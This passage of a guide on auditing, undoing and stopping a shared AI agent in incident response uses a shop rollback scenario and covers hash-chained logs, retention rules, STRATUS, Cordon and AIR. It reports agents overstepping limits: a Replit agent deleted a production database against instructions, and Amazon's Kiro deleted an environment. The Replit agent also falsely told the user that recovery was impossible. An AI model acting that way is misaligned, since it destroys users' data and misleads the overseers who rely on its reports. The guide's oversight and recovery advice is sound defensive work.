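Some formats make later changes easier to notice. Apache SkyWalking's *Session Data* describes an open-source format for coding agents' transcripts. Each record is one line, and software never rewrites a finished file, so a reviewer can cite file and line numbers that stay valid. The rule against rewriting doesn't by itself stop someone with disk access from editing the file.

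A hash chain can reveal such an edit. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and practically any change to the data produces a different code. For each new record r, the logging software computes

new hash = H(previous hash, r),

where H is the hash function. If someone later changes Dee's name to Ben's in one record, that record's hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who can rewrite the whole file could recompute all of them, so the team has to store the latest hash regularly in a place that neither the agent nor the log's administrator can change. A chain also can't detect a record that was false from the start.

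### How long to keep transcripts

A transcript that shows what the agent read also contains any sensitive data in that material, such as customers' addresses or a password logged by mistake. Anthropic states that nothing masks credentials or personal data in the transcripts of sessions on people's own computers. A team should assume the same about a shared agent unless the vendor promises otherwise.

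Keeping transcripts for years therefore creates a growing store of secrets, and data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR limit how long a company may keep customers' data. But if a customer complains in March about an order that the rollback damaged in December, a company that deletes transcripts after 30 days can't establish what the agent did.

The team can resolve most of this conflict by splitting the record. It could keep the short record in the table for several years, with references to messages and queries instead of their contents. It could restrict the full transcript to a few people and delete it after, say, three months. If an incident leads to a dispute, the team can keep its transcript longer. Once the transcript is deleted, the short record would still identify Dee's request and the exact command, but reviewers could no longer read everything the agent had seen.

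Anthropic's retention periods don't fit this plan neatly. It keeps transcripts from people's own computers for six years by default. Claude Tag transcripts have no default period, but Anthropic deletes them when someone deletes the Slack channel or removes it from Claude Tag, or when the company disconnects the workspace. A team that creates a channel for each incident and deletes it after the postmortem would also delete the transcript. Anthropic advises customers to first export anything they must keep.

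Other records may last longer. The Compliance API also has an activity feed of sign-ins, administrative changes and other events, which Anthropic keeps for six years, according to the June copy of Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*. The feed may help the team find out who changed a setting. But the six kinds of actor listed in that copy, such as a signed-in user or an API key, don't include a channel's agent, perhaps because the copy is slightly older than Claude Tag. A simpler download of audit logs covers only a limited period and contains no conversations, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*.

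### Standards, audits and the law

No general rule seems to require an online shop to keep all ten fields for every agent action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide by Nelson and colleagues, SP 800-61 Revision 3, is voluntary for private companies and covers only cybersecurity incidents. A faulty release isn't one, but the guide's definition includes violations of an organisation's security policies. The rollback that the agent helped Dee make might therefore qualify if the shop's policy reserved rollbacks for engineers.

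Nelson and colleagues' incident response guide recommends establishing the sequence of events and which systems and resources each event involved. It leaves detailed procedures to other publications because the procedures change too often. The guide is based on NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework, which adds that organisations should record what investigators do and preserve the integrity and origin of those records. An agent that investigates an attack would produce such records.

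Customers may ask for more than the law requires. Many software companies undergo a SOC 2 audit, in which an accounting firm examines their controls. One of the criteria is that a company authorises, tests, approves and documents changes to its software, infrastructure and data. This applies whether a person or an agent makes the change. An auditor who sampled the 14:20 rollback would probably ask for evidence of approval, and a service-account entry wouldn't provide it. Companies often have a separate procedure that lets emergency changes be approved afterwards, but somebody still has to approve them.

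The EU's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure. An agent that repairs a shop's checkout is unlikely to qualify, but a company that operates a major data centre or internet exchange should check whether its agent does.

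Standard formats can make the records easier to combine. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for metrics, logs and traces, has draft conventions for AI agents that include common names for details such as the agent, conversation, model and tool. A team would probably still have to add its own fields for the requester and the approver. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* explains how customers can retrieve an agent session in OpenTelemetry's format and load it into monitoring tools such as Datadog. Anthropic offers OpenTelemetry logging for Claude Code and its desktop agent, Cowork, but doesn't list it for Claude Tag.

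With a common format, the team could see the agent's deployment command and the failing payments on one timeline. The trace identifier, which systems pass along with each request, could also serve as the shared action identifier. But many monitoring systems keep only a sample of traces to save storage. A sample is enough to measure latency, but an audit may need a trace that wasn't kept, so the team would have to exempt the agent's actions from sampling.

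### Reviewing an action that a person requested

In the postmortem, the team has to describe the rollback without blaming anyone or leaving anything out. A good entry would be: "At 14:19 Dee asked the agent for a rollback. At 14:20 it deployed release 41 to all instances. The tool required no approval, and the agent's session hadn't received Ana's hold." Writing only "Dee rolled back release 42" would be misleading, because she had no access to the deployment tool and didn't choose to deploy to every instance at once. Writing only "The agent rolled back release 42" would leave out her request and make the event look like a software fault.

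Reviewers can then examine why each step seemed reasonable. Dee had customers on the phone who couldn't pay. The thread she was reading contained no warning, and the agent had carried out every earlier request. The administrator had attached the deployment key to the incident channel so that responders could act quickly. Ana had recorded her decision in a different thread. Changing any one of these conditions could have prevented the rollback. Telling Dee to be more careful would leave them all in place for the next person.

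Nelson and colleagues suggest using a lessons-learned meeting to hear from everyone involved in the incident. Here that includes Dee and the administrator, who might not normally attend an engineering postmortem. They also advise sharing each lesson as soon as a team identifies it, because recovery can take weeks. That same afternoon, the checkout team could warn other teams about deployment keys in open channels.

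The agent can't testify about its actions as a person can. If Ana asks it the next day why it went ahead, the model will generate a plausible explanation from the text it has. It has no separate memory of deciding, and the explanation may include reasons that played no part in the decision.

A controlled replay is more informative. The team can give the same model the same instructions and messages, connect it to a test deployment tool, and run Dee's request 20 times. It can then add Ana's hold to the thread and run 20 more trials. If the agent usually deploys in the first set and never in the second, the missing message probably mattered. But 20 trials can't show that a written hold is reliable, because an agent that deployed despite the hold 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not deploying in any of them. The team also has to run the replay before the vendor retires the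 model.

The published postmortem can refer to Dee as "a support colleague", since most readers don't need her name. The restricted audit trail should keep her name in case somebody has to ask her what she saw. If colleagues expect the record to lead to punishment, they may make their requests in private messages or to a personal agent, where the rest of the incident team can't see them.

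## How can an agent's action be stopped or undone?

Suppose again that the deployment tool had no approval gate, and at 14:20 the agent put release 41 back on all 12 instances at Dee's request. The audit trail records how this happened, but it doesn't repair any affected orders. The shop saves about 100 orders a minute, so release 42 saved about 1,800 between 14:02 and 14:20, in a structure that release 41 may misread. Ben can redeploy release 42 in under two minutes, but this won't reverse anything release 41 has done with those orders in the meantime.

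### Four kinds of reversibility

Suppose release 41 stores one address for each order and ships the parcel there. Release 42 stores the billing address in that field and the delivery address in a new one. Release 41 ignores the new field, so it ships orders saved by release 42 to the billing address and reports no error. If one customer in ten has different billing and delivery addresses, 180 of the 1,800 parcels will go to the wrong place.

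The team may face four kinds of consequence, each with its own remedy:

| Kind of action | What the team can get back | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly reversible | The earlier state, with nothing lost | Changing a setting on a server that no customer has used yet |
| Needs a compensating action | A similar result, although the original event still happened | Shipping a parcel to the wrong address, then sending a second one |
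| Recoverable only from a backup | The state when someone made the backup, without later changes | Overwriting the addresses in stored orders |
| Cannot be undone | Nothing | Posting a customer's address in a public channel |

The same command can belong to different rows depending on the system. Deleting a file is exactly reversible if the system keeps old versions, and may be permanent if it doesn't.

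*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have permission, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. An old address in a log meets the first condition, but the agent can't restore it without write access to the database. The 14:20 rollback no longer meets the third condition once the warehouse ships a parcel.

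Few of the tools that agents can call seem to be exactly reversible. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 such tools into five classes. Of the 203 that do more than read, they provisionally rated 31 as exactly reversible and put 115 in the most severe class, which includes sending content to outsiders. Sufi then reviewed a sample that included all 31, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and only two tools in the sample ended up rated as exactly reversible. These ratings are judgements about what the tools could do, not measurements of damage. Even so, a team would be wise to test a restore before relying on it.

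*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can reverse only some of the agent's effects on the outside world. After a reset of the context alone, an agent that no longer knows it deployed release 41 may misdiagnose the consequences or repeat the deployment.

### How to make a reversible change

Suppose the agent finds that the checkout page retries each failed payment five times, and proposes lowering the limit to two to reduce load. The steps below follow the sequence that Zhao and colleagues recommend for a change to production, together with a saved copy of the old setting:

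1. **Check the preconditions.** The agent confirms that the limit is still five, that nobody is deploying anything, and that no other service depends on this setting.
2. **Save the prior state.** It stores the current configuration and checks that the copy is readable. If this fails, it stops.
3. **Preview the change.** A dry run shows which instances and settings would change. If the team requires approval, the agent asks for it now.
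4. **Apply it to a small share of traffic.** The agent changes one of the 12 instances, which engineers call a canary.
5. **Test the outcome.** It compares failed payments and completed orders on that instance with those on the other 11.
6. **Keep or revert.** If the results are good, the agent changes the remaining instances. Otherwise it restores the saved setting and checks that the instance has recovered.

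A success message from the deployment tool can't replace step 5. The test also needs enough traffic. One instance handles about eight payment attempts a minute, or 16 in two minutes. If the change does nothing and 6% of payments still fail, there is a 37% chance (0.94^16) that all 16 attempts succeed. To bring this chance below 5%, the team would need 49 attempts without a failure, which takes about six minutes. Testing on three instances would take two minutes but expose three times as many customers to a bad change.

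The two-minute pause in the earlier approval request for release 41 would therefore catch a release that fails completely, but it couldn't reliably show that the errors had stopped.

Reverting can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a text file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then restored the file from a saved copy, which erased the colleague's edit. A program that merged the changes kept the colleague's edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a test database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a comparison with the saved state would have shown a perfect restore. Before reverting, the agent should therefore check whether anyone else has changed the same thing since step 2.

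### Why a plain rollback is unsafe for the 1,800 orders

A plain rollback of release 42 could pass every step in that sequence and still damage delivery addresses. The preview would be correct, payments would succeed on the first instance, and the alert would clear. The test would measure only failed payments, so the team might not notice the damage until customers complained about missing parcels.

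Restoring the database as well, from a backup made just before 14:02, would let release 41 read everything in it, but the shop would lose 1,800 paid orders.

If the agent had respected Ana's hold, the team could have used a safer plan:

1. Pause the transfer of orders to the warehouse. Customers can still pay, but no parcel leaves with the wrong address.
2. Copy every order saved since 14:02 to a separate table, including both addresses, and check the number of orders.
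3. Look for a repair that doesn't affect storage. Ben may be able to switch off the faulty code or fix it in a release 43, so that nobody needs release 41.
4. If the team does need release 41, close the checkout for a few minutes. Chen updates the copy with the latest orders, then writes each delivery address into the field that release 41 reads, after trying the script on test data.
5. Deploy release 41 to one instance, place a few test orders, and compare some converted orders with the copy.
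6. Deploy it to the other instances, reopen the checkout, and restart the warehouse transfer last.

The copy matters because step 4 overwrites the billing addresses. Chen also has to convert every order saved until the checkout closes, which would be 3,800 orders by 14:40.

Closing the checkout for five minutes turns away everyone who tries to pay in that time. Release 42 fails 6% of payments, so leaving it running would turn away as many people in about 83 minutes (5 / 0.06). If Ben can finish release 43 within an hour, the team will probably lose fewer sales by leaving release 42 running, as long as the failed payments are its only fault.

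If the agent has already rolled back, the team should still pause the warehouse first. If Ben redeploys release 42 at 14:30, the new delivery field will be empty in about 1,000 orders that release 41 saved. Chen can fill it in by copying the address from the old field. Parcels that have already left need a compensating action, such as asking the carrier to redirect them or sending replacements.

The shop could have avoided most of this work by spreading the migration over two releases. The first would add the new field but keep the delivery address in the old one too, so release 41 could still read every order. The second would change the old field once nobody expected to need release 41.

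### Agents with a built-in undo

Only one of the two systems with write access in the survey by Zhao and colleagues has a built-in undo. The other is Microsoft's Nissist. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system resolved 77% of simple cases and 53% of hard ones without human intervention in a user study. The paper's worked example shows the system running a database query, which wouldn't need an undo.

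The other system, STRATUS, has an undo mechanism at its centre. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, designed it to group up to 20 commands into a transaction, a set of changes that it keeps or reverses together. It records the state of the system before the first command and calculates a severity score before and after the transaction:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × missed service targets + w₃ × unhealthy machines,

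where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. If the score is no higher at the end than at the start, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise, a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent.

STRATUS waits until the agent finishes a repair before deciding whether to undo it, because a good repair can make things worse at first. In one example, the score, where higher is worse, rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves programs off a faulty machine, then falls to 9. In another, the agent installs a bad version of a program and the score rises from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the change and the score returns to 15.

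STRATUS refuses commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. It also lets only one of its agents make changes at a time.

Undoing failed repairs made a large difference for STRATUS on AIOpsLab, a benchmark of faults in test applications. With the model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems, while the best other agent solved six. It solved only two without retries, and three when it could retry but not undo the failed attempt first. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the result makes sense because a failed repair can leave a system harder to fix. Retries raised the average time per problem from just over one minute to about 13.

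On ITBench, the older benchmark that restarts can fool, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, eight of them by restarting programs.

STRATUS would probably have kept the plain rollback of release 42, because alerts would clear and the score would fall. The score would fall because its formula doesn't count parcels with the wrong address. A team that uses such a score has to add checks for the data that matters to its business and have them working before the incident starts.

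An undo also can't retrieve a sent message, so some systems delay messages. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an incident agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Each step looks reasonable, but the message could reveal the key. The Cordon system makes local changes in a separate copy of the files and holds outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task. It then applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards both.

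In the researchers' own test of 45 risky tasks, Cordon caught the problem before it took effect in all 45, compared with 14 for methods based on existing defences. The drawback for an incident team is that colleagues may need the agent's findings before the task is over. Splitting the investigation into short tasks would help, but Cordon could then miss a risk that only appears across several of them.

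Several agents can also interfere with each other. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds an agent's irreversible actions until no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. If the task fails, the software cancels the actions it hasn't released and tries to compensate for the rest. According to *POLAR* (2026), another system, SagaLLM, prepares a compensating action for each step when it plans the work, and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. Since a language model writes the compensating actions, a team should test them as carefully as the original steps.

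Agent designs that include rollback are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found some form of rollback in only 27 of the 435 works it classified.

### An incident response for the agent's own mistakes

The systems above mostly try to undo a change that didn't work, but an agent can also do harm while completing its task. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies the usual stages of incident response to this problem. For each kind of mistake, a developer writes a rule that sets out when it applies, what to check and what the agent should do if the check finds a problem. For example, one rule applies whenever the agent runs Python code. The check is whether the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it has, the agent is told to delete the copy and look for others.

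After dealing with the mistake, AIR ends the original task and then has the agent write a rule that blocks similar plans in future. The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on coding, simulated household and web-browsing tasks, and report success rates above 90% for detecting mistakes, repairing them and preventing them from recurring.

The coding tests covered 25 kinds of risky behaviour. Xiao and colleagues treat 18 of them as impossible to repair, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. The agent repaired all 122 mistakes in the other seven kinds. AIR therefore works well when a repair is possible, but the worst mistakes at the shop might not be repairable.

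AIR also checks for a mistake only after the step that caused it has run. In the coding tests, the check took about 7 seconds and the repair about 11. At the shop, 30 orders would arrive in those 18 seconds. Ending the original task could also do harm if the agent was halfway through repairing a live service.

The household agent repaired 92% of its mistakes when a rule told it what to do and 81% when it had to work out its own response. This benefit from written instructions may be the most useful result for an incident team. Teams already write runbooks for service faults, and they could write similar ones for an agent that has deployed the wrong release or posted a secret. A person should write or check these runbooks, because when GPT-5 wrote the rules, some contained impossible steps such as restoring a deleted file.

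### Two cases of damage to production

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that found 547 confirmed safety failures by coding agents in 16,586 reported issues. The study rated 326 of them high or critical, and more than 65% happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting something up. People report problems more often than successes, so these numbers don't measure how often agents fail.

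In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from Replit when it deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it had write access to live data, and his instruction was the only safeguard. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

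The cause of the second case is disputed. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending was unavailable for about 13 hours in one region in China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying an engineer's role had broader permissions than intended and the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a manual command. Amazon later required a second person's review for access to production.

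The agent's choice mattered even if Amazon is right that the permissions were the main fault, because an engineer with too much access might never think of deleting the environment to solve a small problem. Either way, the remedy for a team that uses agents is narrower permissions and a second reviewer for destructive changes. Agents can also be wrong about whether their actions can be undone. In the Replit case, Lemkin got his data back because he tested the agent's claim that it couldn't be recovered.

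### How to stop a shared agent

Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, in the copy of July 2026, lists six ways to stop the agent from responding:

| Control | What it does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ask it to stay quiet in a thread | The agent stops following the thread unless someone mentions it | All its access |
| Remove it from the channel | It can no longer read or post there | Its memory, scheduled tasks and stored keys |
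| Switch it off for the channel | It doesn't respond even if someone invites it back | The same |
| Detach the channel's own settings | The channel loses its extra access | Access that it inherits from wider settings |
| Delete an access bundle | The keys in the bundle stop working in every channel that used it | Memory, scheduled tasks and, for a short time, access in running sessions |
| Uninstall the app | The agent leaves the whole workspace | Stored keys and data |

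Any channel member can use the first two, unless a Slack administrator has restricted removal. Only an Owner can switch the agent off for a channel or delete a bundle, so the team needs to know who can reach an Owner at night.

If Ana sees the rollback begin at 14:20, Ben should cancel the deployment in the deployment tool before anyone takes any of these steps. Removing the agent from the channel wouldn't recall the command, because the tool receives all of it at the start and then spends 83 seconds working through the instances. Ben should then disable the agent's account in the tool so that the tool refuses the agent's next request. After that, an Owner can delete the bundle.

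Deleting the bundle alone may not end access immediately, because running sessions may briefly keep the revoked key, and Anthropic doesn't say for how long. A signed token that lasts ten minutes would allow time for seven more deployments of 83 seconds each. Deleting a bundle also removes access from every other channel that uses it, so a deployment key should have its own bundle.

A channel's scheduled tasks stay saved when someone removes the agent, and they resume when someone adds it back. Suppose Ben had set up an hourly task that rolls back the checkout service whenever errors exceed 5%. If the team removed the agent that afternoon and added it back the next morning, the task could roll back a release that nobody had connected with the incident. The team should list and disable the channel's scheduled tasks before removing the agent. It should also check other systems for jobs the agent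 created, such as a timed database script, because these can run without the agent.

Stopping an agent partway through a change can leave the service in a worse state than finishing or reversing the change. If Ben cancels the deployment after seven instances, those seven run release 41 and the other five run release 42. The two releases then save orders to the database in different forms. The team should pause the warehouse, block further deployments, and use the logs to mark each step as finished, not started or unknown. Release 41 will have saved only a few dozen orders, so the team would probably return the seven instances to release 42 and then fill in the delivery fields missing from those orders.

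Repeating a step marked "unknown" can do new harm. *Always-On Agents* describes systems that restart and repeat actions they had already carried out. Suppose the agent was refunding the delivery charge for the 180 misdirected parcels when someone stopped it. If a new session starts from the top of the list, some customers will get two refunds. Before restarting, the team can compare the list with the payment provider's records. It is safer still to give each refund its own reference number from the start and have the provider reject any number it has already processed.
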